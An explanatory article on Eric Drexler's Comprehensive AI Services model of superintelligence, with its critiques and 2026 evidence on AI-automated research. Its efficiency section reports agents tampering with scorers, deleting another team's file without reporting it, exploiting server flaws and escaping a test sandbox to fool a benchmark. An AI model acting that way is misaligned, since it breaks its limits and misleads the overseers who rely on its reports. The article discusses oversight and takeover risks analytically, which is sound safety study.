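# Comprehensive AI Services: Eric Drexler's model of superintelligence without a single agent

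## What are comprehensive AI services?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could arrive and how people could organise it. In this model, superintelligence is a growing pool of AI services, each performing a task for a person or another program. Together the services can do any task, because some of them develop new services. No single system has to be a mind, have aims of its own or rewrite itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, as an alternative to the picture that then dominated the study of AI risk.

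That picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in a 1966 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added that people would stay in control only if the machine was "docile enough" to explain how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined that danger in detail in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The scenario centres on what Drexler calls an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single, opaque system with general abilities that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world.

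Drexler keeps Good's feedback loop and drops the assumption that it has to run inside one machine.

Drexler was by then best known for early work on nanotechnology. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, had urged Drexler around 1990 to write up some ideas on AI safety. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described the delay that followed as "decades of procrastination on something important". Drexler eventually wrote the text as a series of Google Docs, shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to debates among AI safety researchers. Oxford's archive record of *Reframing superintelligence* dates the finished report to January 2019. Its origins still show in its forty loosely linked sections, which overlap a good deal and use terms in slightly different ways.

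### Recursion without a self

Drexler's core argument is that if advances in AI let people automate any human task, piece by piece, they also let people automate the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. Because AI research produces better AI, each gain helps to bring about the next. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. This process improves a stock of algorithms, training methods and tools, much as happens in today's research community, where no one laboratory or program is the "self" that gets better.

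AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these jobs requires competence at everything, and researchers had already automated a few of them when Drexler was writing. They were using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to find neural network designs that beat those of human experts. In the 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind who thought that tuning hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run) would always require human judgment. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind then published a paper showing a system that did the tuning better than people.

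This doesn't rule out a self-improving machine, since one could imagine packing the whole research process into a single system. Drexler replies first that putting a boundary around the process doesn't simplify it, and that requiring the system to be tightly integrated, autonomous and active in the world only adds engineering work. Second, he argues that a machine that can improve itself must already be good at developing AI. Its builders will have had weaker versions with some of the same skill and used them in their ordinary research. By the time anyone could package the whole process in a single system, it would already be running as part of that research.

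The argument from timing is the better of the two, because companies in a competitive industry would rather not wait. But it establishes only an order of events, and it assumes that AI can take over *any* human task. Drexler expected fundamental innovations and the definition of new search spaces for automated systems to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought partial automation would still matter because it lets researchers build and test their insights faster.

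### Why the pool counts as general

A collection of narrow services can handle new tasks because creating a service is itself a task, according to Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). There will always be tasks that nobody has built a service for. When one comes up, a service-creating service trains a new system for it or assembles one from existing services. In Drexler's talk, this is how the C in CAIS, "comprehensive", provides the generality that the G stands for in AGI.

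Drexler also pictures this idea spatially, with every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space, like a tile on a floor. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower backstop, a system that can train a new service on demand using additional data and computing time. Below that is a broader backstop that uses more resources, a whole AI research operation that searches over designs, training algorithms and data sets.

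The space could be more than a metaphor. Neural networks represent sentences, images and products as vectors (long lists of numbers), and a common measure of how alike two things are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(q, k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\|q\|\,\|k\|}$$

If $q$ represents a task and $k$ a service, a program can send the task to the highest-scoring service. Large-scale lookup of this kind was feasible by 2018. Drexler cites an algorithm, which the retailer Alibaba was using to recommend products, that found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

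The pool may contain agents. Drexler is inclined to use that word for any system best thought of as directed toward goals that plans and interacts with the world, and a self-driving car qualifies. At the other end of the range sits Drexler's favourite example, translation. A superb translator of chemistry textbooks would need to know a lot of chemistry, and a superb translator of novels would need to know a lot about people. Yet the system takes in one string of characters and puts out another, and Drexler sees no agent there, however much the system knows. (Why a system with so much knowledge would have no goals beyond the text is a further argument.)

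### Learning, competence and the frozen model

In everyday use, "intelligence" means both the ability to learn and competence at solving problems, but the model depends on keeping the two separate. People call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems now. Good's definition covers only competence. In humans the two abilities occur together, but one can imagine a drug that stops a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories without impairing the engineer's ability to solve problems.

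Separating training from use is standard practice in machine learning. Developers train a model and then freeze it, so each version they release can be a fixed piece of software. Reinforcement learning rewards shape a system during training but play no part when it later does its job. Freezing the model is important for safety because customers then run the same system that testers examined.

Shah was not fully persuaded, and pointed out that the worry about such systems is usually about those that keep learning or planning while in use. A trained system with access to an external memory, Shah argued, could do its own planning outside the training procedure. This is a good objection, because what a frozen model does still depends on what it reads and stores.

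Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. A translation service doesn't need to include the machinery for building AI. Self-driving cars show the benefit of this separation. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If $N$ cars pool their experience, they collect a given amount of it in $1/N$ of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to $1/N$. A central team trains the next version, tests it and sends it out as a download. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Improvement happens in a development process that people can inspect, and the cars on the road don't change until the next release. Drexler summarizes the general principle as "stable systems build stable systems".

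### Where the people stand

If AI research speeds up and people remain slow, competition would seem to push the people out. Drexler's response is to distinguish three kinds of human involvement:

- Participation means acting inside the research loop, where a person can hold things up.
- Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, so that research heads somewhere useful.
- Monitoring means watching information flows, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that someone can step in if something looks dangerous.

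Only human participation is part of the research loop itself, so a laboratory could fully automate its basic research and keep human guidance and monitoring without losing speed. Drexler adds that basic research produces algorithms and components, which need not interact directly with the outside world. Applications do, but human involvement is part of developing them, since developers must ask customers what they want in order to build the right thing.

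Monitoring research doesn't slow it down, but stopping it does. Monitors who never stop anything add no safety, so the delay depends on how often they have to intervene. Drexler leaves open what they should look for and expects later experience and safety research to settle it. Research may also move faster than people can read its results. Drexler proposes having AI systems do much of the criticism and monitoring, which only works if those systems do not conceal one another's failures.

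### A worked example: engineering design

Drexler uses design engineering as a test case because it closely resembles the dangerous scenario. A useful design system has to model the world, form plans and talk with people, and Bostrom had warned that even a system that only answers questions might use people as unwitting tools. Drexler responds by dividing the design job into separate tasks.

If a town wants a footbridge, a conversational service talks with the town's engineers, looks at their sketches and writes an informal description of what they want. Another service translates the description into technical specifications such as loads, materials and budget, and checks with the engineers when something is unclear. The next step is the core of the process, a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including constraints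 so obvious that nobody wrote them down. Good solutions go into a shared library in a form that later projects can reuse. The engineers choose from several options with different trade-offs between cost, looks and lifespan. The chosen design must pass screening before anyone builds it, and experience with the finished bridge informs later designs.

Separate services develop and upgrade the design tools. No component in the chain is tasked with improving its own structure or steering the world at large towards a preferred state. A single AGI agent that designed bridges would still have to do every job in the chain, but out of sight, since, as Drexler writes, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away."

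Drexler acknowledges that leaving the final choice to people does not make the arrangement foolproof. People can ask for things that harm them, and competition for market share can favour products that are seductive rather than good, as it already does with junk food and viral news.

### A forecast and a piece of advice

Drexler both describes AI development and recommends a way of doing it. He says research is becoming more automated, its products perform tasks for clients, and this pattern can continue without a sharp break up to the superintelligent level, where services do their tasks far better than any human. He recommends that developers deliberately keep to this pattern, because separate services can compete with and criticise one another, and because engineers can test a system made of distinct parts piece by piece. Drexler calls it fortunate that the description and the recommendation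 agree. Developers will adopt safety advice more readily if it fits the direction their industry is already taking.

The description and the advice could stop agreeing. If companies found that integrated agents sold better, the description would be wrong, and the advice might still be sound, but following it would mean giving up sales. Drexler partly expects this. Many people want to build AGI, and services that can build anything would make it easier, so Drexler thinks someone probably will build it "unless actively prevented". Drexler also doesn't see a sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. The forecast is that very capable services will come first, and the advice is about what people do after that.

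### How automated is AI research now?

In 2019 the evidence for the loop was a handful of papers on topics such as architecture search, but by 2026 companies were reporting how much of their new code AI wrote. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of new production code at Anthropic, its developer, according to Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude* (2026). Engineers who approve code they no longer write have moved some way from participation towards guidance, much as Drexler expected.

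Code is only part of research, however. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share is one of three measures that the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with how well people oversee the actions of AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

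Shares of code also say little about speed. An outside estimate from earlier in the year, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), was that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times in January. A speed-up of $s$ saves a fraction $1 - 1/s$ of the time, which for 1.6 comes to 37.5%. AI could thus write four-fifths of a company's code and save its engineers little more than a third of their time. (The estimate predates Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, so it may well be too low by now.)

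The most thorough outside assessment came from the evaluation group METR in November. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It is harder to say how much of that doubling AI itself caused, since extra staff and computing power also speed up a company's work. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Measurement is also getting harder as the models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The direction of the change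 fits Drexler's forecast well, but the size of AI's effect is much less certain.

Senior people at the laboratories now discuss how to slow the loop. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. (Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning refines it.) A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring what its AI does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Under a rule like Pachocki's, research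 could advance only as fast as monitoring allowed. In Drexler's model, monitoring runs alongside research without slowing it, which assumes that the monitors can keep up.

Drexler expected a diverse set of specialised tools to automate AI research, but at Anthropic a single family of general-purpose models writes most of the code, leads a quarter of the research and is also the product.

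## Why might very capable services have no goals of their own?

A general-purpose model that writes most of a company's code is less worrying if it has no aims beyond its current task. Drexler thinks a system can easily be very capable without having aims of its own, and that people expect the two to go together because the only high-level intelligence they know is a product of evolution. Minds evolved to guide an organism through a whole life, whereas software does a job for someone, who can then switch it off or replace it.

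### What rationality requires

One reason to expect goals comes from decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. Take an agent that can compare any two gambles and never prefers them in a circle. Small changes in the odds never make its preferences jump, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which of the two it prefers. Then there is a way to give each outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its utility, so that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility:

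$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. One might easily conclude from this that any sufficiently rational machine must have goals for the world and pursue them.

Drexler objects that the conditions are very easy to meet. An agent violates them only if no utility function could fit its choices. A system that never acts can't violate them, and neither can one that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. A fixed translation model also meets them, since each translation is a single act. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the model outputs and 0 to everything else fits its behavior. The same kind of function fits a terrible translator, so an observer can't tell whether a system has aims by checking that it meets the conditions.

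More knowledge makes such a function better at its task without changing any of this. Drexler's other examples include models that predict what an agent will do next or whether people would approve of an outcome. A self-driving car could use superintelligent predictions of human disapproval to help it steer while still going only where its passenger asked.

Translation is an easier case than today's AI agents, which call a frozen model many times and feed the results of each step into the next. The model is still a fixed function, but the whole system takes many actions, which together can amount to pursuing a goal.

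Even if every service is a rational agent, Drexler argues, the pool as a whole need not be one. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and game theory is full of rational agents who end up with an outcome that all of them would gladly swap for another. An old voting puzzle of Condorcet's makes the point with less machinery. Suppose three services vote on designs for the town's footbridge. One ranks them arch, beam, cable. Another prefers beam, cable, arch, and the last prefers cable, arch, beam. By two votes to one, the group prefers the arch to the beam, the beam to the cable and the cable to the arch. A utility function for the group would need

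$$u(\text{arch}) > u(\text{beam}) > u(\text{cable}) > u(\text{arch}),$$

which is impossible.

Drexler regards this disunity as useful as long as the services don't collude, because a client can ask one service to criticise what another proposed. Modelling the pool of services as a single agent rules out that option by assumption. People could still assemble an agent out of services, and Drexler considers the accidental emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern, but the theorem gives no reason to think such behaviour has to emerge.

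### Goals that come to an end

A separate reason for worry is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists these means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In a conversation around 1990, Minsky gave Drexler the example of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess, and which therefore has a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware.

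Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and resources that arrive next year would not help it do that. Minsky's machine causes trouble because the words "best possible" set no limit. Drexler also points out that Bostrom claimed convergence only for "a wide range" of goals, and suggested that those goals had to concern the future. Drexler concludes that convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that nearly all practical tasks have limits or can easily be given them. These tasks include the work of running the pool, such as developing a new service, monitoring quality and installing upgrades.

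Shah adds that a service with a bounded task will still pursue one of these subgoals if it helps before the task ends. For example, an agent with an hour's work to do has a reason to keep running for that hour, and perhaps to use someone else's computer.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, but training may not produce the combination the developers wanted. Shah mentions "inner optimisers", systems that develop their own search process during training and use it to pursue an objective that may differ from the one the developers trained for. A limit written into the task description might not be represented inside such a system.

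Drexler acknowledges that the pool of services as a whole will drift towards everything on Bostrom's list. Companies keep useful software running, competition improves the technology, and services attract resources because people will pay for them. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for how plants turn towards light, and compares the pool to the global economy, which has the same tendencies without having a will.

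### Two ways to cure cancer

In a passage from *The Value Learning Problem* that Drexler quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used cancer research to show how a worthy goal could go wrong. In his example, someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient. That wording doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments, all of which would speed up the work. The instruction protects only the patient, and a longer one would probably leave something out too.

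Drexler doubts that anyone would organise the work like this. Cancer research involves many different jobs. Some people develop laboratory techniques or model how cells behave, while others compare rival proposals and allocate funding. Doctors and patients make decisions about treatment, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the rest. AI systems could come to do the technical and managerial jobs one by one. The law already requires human oversight of work such as clinical trials, so Drexler treats oversight as part of the task. AI could improve that oversight by describing how each proposal would affect people and predicting which parts they would object to.

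A service that designs a drug trial has to produce one that reviewers will accept, and it doesn't need a complete theory of human welfare to do that. Nobody has to define the job formally either, just as developers didn't have to define good translation before they could train a translator.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report, liked the general approach but found it hard to picture how the services would cure cancer, especially given the objections of another commenter, Wei Dai. McCluskey first understood the report to mean that people would break the goal into narrower tasks and check each one, which might delay a cure by hours to months. After rereading the report, McCluskey described a more complicated picture in the comments on Shah's summary, in which senior decision-makers would have a planning service strong enough to produce dangerously broad plans and would probably restrict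 access to it.

Wei Dai's objection in the same discussion is about that planning service. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer. It counts as a bounded service because it works for a limited time and then stops. Wei Dai asks why that should prevent it from producing a plan that wipes out humanity, with steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who reads the plan can reject it, but someone in a hurry could remove the part of the planner that makes plans readable for people and send its output straight to machines.

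Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, where people could find them more easily. He felt this made the problem easier but couldn't fully explain why. When Wei Dai asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly, Shah agreed that it was a crux and that the arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

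Wei Dai seems to be right, because a time limit on the planner doesn't limit what the plan does. The second way of curing cancer is safer because people review the steps, and only for as long as they do.

### Efficiency as a constraint

Drexler also expects services to stick to their tasks because doing anything else wastes resources. He writes that optimised parts of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Designing a system heavily for one purpose removes what it would need for another, which is why a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers.

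The argument comes with conditions. The objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and it must charge the system both for resources and for side effects that people would mind. One could write it as

$$\text{score} = \text{task value} - a \times \text{resources used} - b \times \text{unwanted effects}$$

where developers choose the weights $a$ and $b$. They can set the charge for computing power well above its market price if they want a leaner system. With both weights high, harder optimisation makes the system safer. If $b$ is zero, or if the grader can't see the unwanted effects, the same pressure rewards any shortcut that saves effort.

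Agents do take such shortcuts. The security company Gray Swan measures how often in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The test covers 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks, and its main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

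| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent was assigned to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. With $b$ set to zero, the formula above gives this solution an excellent score.

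The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but they can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability, and developers can evidently reduce it. That is mildly encouraging for Drexler's model, but bounded, everyday tasks were not enough by themselves to prevent cheating.

Agents can also cheat without encouragement. The UK's AI Security Institute did not prompt any model to cheat in the evaluations behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), and it describes the rates it found as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had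 seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Giving each task to a fresh copy with no memory of the previous one, as Drexler prefers, might well prevent cheating from carrying over in this way.

Claude has behaved similarly on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations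 until it had checked its safeguards.

According to the Korean forum PyTorchKR's summary of the report (2026), most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked round the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of them, but notes that people give AI vague tasks every day.

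Persistence is close to what we would expect from Shah's proviso. Getting past a barrier helps with almost any task, however short, and limiting what counts as success doesn't limit how a system can pursue it. Faisal recounts, for example, that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer.

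All these agents were trying to complete a task, or to appear to have completed it. None of the reports describes an agent that kept working towards a goal of its own after the task ended, which is what the classic fear of AGI agents requires. But this is weak evidence that no such goals exist, because a test that ends with the task would hardly ever reveal them. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts after four more serious incidents, in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no further cases as severe. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a long-term plan that didn't involve the internet.

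Some evidence also suggests that small cheats lead to bigger ones. Faisal cites research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A quotation in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same link for higher-stakes settings.

Drexler could fairly reply that nobody properly penalised these agents for their side effects. But someone would first have to specify those side effects, which is much the same difficulty as in Soares's cancer example. Drexler proposes training separate models to predict human approval and using them to flag plans that people would object to. These models don't need a complete list of rules in advance, but they do need to recognise harmful shortcuts that look like good work.

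### Advice without a motive to persuade

An adviser can only affect the world through the client's decision, so the cheapest way to improve its results may be to work on the client. Drexler thinks that developers can remove this incentive by changing how they score advice. The obvious method is to score it by its results:

$$S_{\text{results}} = P(\text{accepted}) \times V(\text{outcome if accepted})$$

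where $P$ is a probability and $V$ the value of an outcome, with a refusal counting as zero. Suppose that a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it. If the adviser describes it honestly, the client accepts with probability 0.5, for a score of 5. If the adviser exaggerates the benefits, the probability rises to 0.9 and the score to 9. Training on this score would teach the system to exaggerate.

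Drexler's alternative leaves the probability out:

$$S_{\text{conditional}} = V(\text{outcome if accepted})$$

Both versions of the advice now score 10, and exaggeration gains nothing.

The new rule removes the reward for manipulation but adds no penalty, so it wouldn't discourage a system that had already learned to manipulate elsewhere, say from users who gave confident answers high ratings. The rule might also fail to remove the reward. An overexcited client might carry out the plan more energetically and raise its value to 11, which would reward exaggeration again.

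Drexler worries that the market pressure behind junk food and viral news will also favour appealing advice, whatever scoring rule the designers intended. Data from Gray Swan's tracker suggest that this is already a real concern. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design tricks), though these rates don't show the cause. Drexler expects people to use AI for large-scale deception in pursuit of profit and power, and thinks an effective defence will probably also need AI-enabled communication that can influence large audiences.

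## Do AI services tend to turn into agents?

The market pressure that favours appealing advice may also favour agents, if they earn more than services do. Drexler doubts that AGI agents would earn more. In the section of his 2019 report titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", he argues that customers pay for results, such as a finished car journey or a proved theorem. No single result requires every skill, and a service that develops new services can supply any missing skill. Curiosity and old ambitions will keep some researchers working towards AGI agents, but Drexler thinks that economic and military competition are stronger forces and that neither in itself requires such agents.

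Competition pushes people to hand some decisions to machines. Drexler expects machines to take control wherever speed matters most, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and mistakes in them do more harm. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by gut feeling. A strategy chosen slowly can still include fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for a swift counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

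Drexler also makes large concessions. He admits that no sharp line separates services from agents and that services make AGI agents easier to build, and he warns that people might deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals. His example is "money-maximizers", which he says present particularly difficult problems. This example is in tension with the claim about value, because making money is a service that most customers never want to end.

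### People as the slow part

The best-known argument that agents will outcompete other kinds of AI is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a pseudonymous essay that predates Drexler's report. It argues against tool AI, which only computes and informs and leaves every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern answers that people would rather get to their destination without having to drive than be given directions.

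The economic half of the essay relies on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose people account for a share $h$ of the time, and AI makes the rest $s$ times as fast. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

The overall speedup never exceeds $1/h$, however large $s$ becomes. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

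People may also stop adding anything useful to a system's decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. People who rely on a system also lose the skill they would need to check it.

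The formula is less of a problem for Drexler's leaders when their decisions take much longer to carry out than to make. If a board takes one day to choose a strategy that takes 99 days to carry out, it accounts for only 1% of the total time. But if AI makes the execution 99 times as fast, the board accounts for half. It can keep up by making bigger decisions less often, which means giving the systems more discretion. Drexler allows for this, since a strategy that people approve can permit great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, but people decide less as the strategy permits more.

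### Action as a way of learning

The essay's technical half argues that agents will be better even at pure prediction, because choosing what to do helps a system learn. A network can choose which parts of its input to attend to and how long to keep computing. A training algorithm can choose which examples to learn from, and a design algorithm can choose the architecture. A system connected to a laboratory could choose its next experiment.

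A system that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within an error of $\varepsilon$. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them. If it can instead ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time, it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples instead of 1,000.

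Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A large set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied the recordings would have nothing to imitate. An agent can try its best guess and improve on it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then played against itself, and this self-play took it from professional to superhuman level. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

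Gwern later added Drexler's report to the essay's reading list, with a note that Drexler expects narrow tool AI to win out economically. Drexler's position is slightly different, because his pool of services includes agents. He also expects AI research to be automated by services that select data, tune training runs and design networks. Most of the technical half of the essay therefore counts against tool AI but fits the services model quite well. Choosing the next training example, for instance, is a bounded action. The essay's proof shows that being able to act helps a system do a task, but this is no reason to give the system a goal that never ends. The economic half of the essay still applies in full, because it concerns the human review that Drexler's safety case depends on.

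The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reply to the technical half. He accepts that people will build agents and doesn't insist on keeping a human in the loop. But he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict fixed data. He described GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter attached. The forklift is a system that predicts the next piece of text, and training it took 99.9% of the computation. The adapter made it a useful chatbot.

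Barak's picture explains where the ability came from, and prediction did far better than Gwern's essay would suggest. But the picture is less reassuring about control, because a small adapter can determine what a very large model does. A system could therefore get nearly all its knowledge from passive prediction and still act as an agent.

### A company without a chief executive

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's forecast. Ngo expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But Ngo disagreed about what happens next, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

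Many tasks don't divide neatly between services. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing the critique, revising it along the way, and couldn't see how one service for understanding and another for writing would share that work. A unified system may still have parts, but Ngo expected parts with roles people can specify to be outcompeted by parts that training shapes freely, as was already happening on simpler tasks. If many services needed the same mental abilities, putting those abilities in one system would also be more efficient.

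Ngo sees no reason for a company to keep its chief executive once that person can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out. The services would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

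Shah thought executives would stay, much as drivers nearly always follow Google Maps but check that it isn't sending them down a closed road. Checking takes little effort, since the AI adviser does most of the thinking. Ngo replied that such a person is only there to stop the AI if necessary. The AI would in effect be the chief executive, with people as its board of directors. Shah answered that people have much more control over today's chief executives than they would have over a superintelligent maximiser. Both thought the answer depended on how well large tasks can be broken into parts.

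An open-ended money-making agent would appeal to its owner because it would find its own tasks, whereas someone who buys bounded services has to keep thinking of the next one. A cautious owner would limit the agent to a fixed budget and a three-month term, but if the term renewed automatically, it would do little to limit the agent.

In a 2023 discussion of the report, one commenter suggested how Drexler might answer. If a million people tell the same model to make money, they will try the same strategies and compete away the profits. Only owners who already have a private advantage would do better than an index fund. Competition may well hold down earnings in this way, but people buy lottery tickets despite poor returns, and poor returns won't stop them from running money-making agents either. The commenter also worried about fraud, which would be profitable if AI helped criminals commit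 it more than it helped banks detect it.

### One model for every task

Foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, are the hardest test of the services model. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early example, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that the report had, perhaps unintentionally, left readers with a different picture, in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task and automation spreads slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

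Barnett used invented figures to show why the difference matters. Suppose it costs \$1 trillion to train a model for one task from scratch. Alternatively, a general model costs \$999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another \$1 billion. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating $n$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{separate}} = 1000\,n, \qquad C_{\text{shared}} = 999 + n$$

Automating the first task costs the same with a separate system as with a general model shared across tasks. Automating a hundred tasks costs \$100 trillion with separate systems but only about \$1.1 trillion with the shared model. Automation could therefore go from almost nothing to almost everything quite quickly, and only a few companies could afford to build the general model.

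Barnett still expected some specialisation, because small models are cheaper to run and a translation service can do without most of what an AI chief executive would need to know. But nearly all services would be built on a few base models, so a flaw in one could spread throughout the economy. Barnett thought this risk might be roughly offset because a few companies are easier to control than many. He saw foundation models as a reason to update Drexler's model without abandoning it.

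In a review of the report that same year, Drexler admitted that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. He judged that the abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", because one general technology was now providing many distinct services, and its generality made it easier to specialise. This is fair as far as the definitions go, since the 2019 report defined services by the tasks they perform and never required a separate network for each. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's criticism recalled Drexler saying that the whole pool of services could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building.

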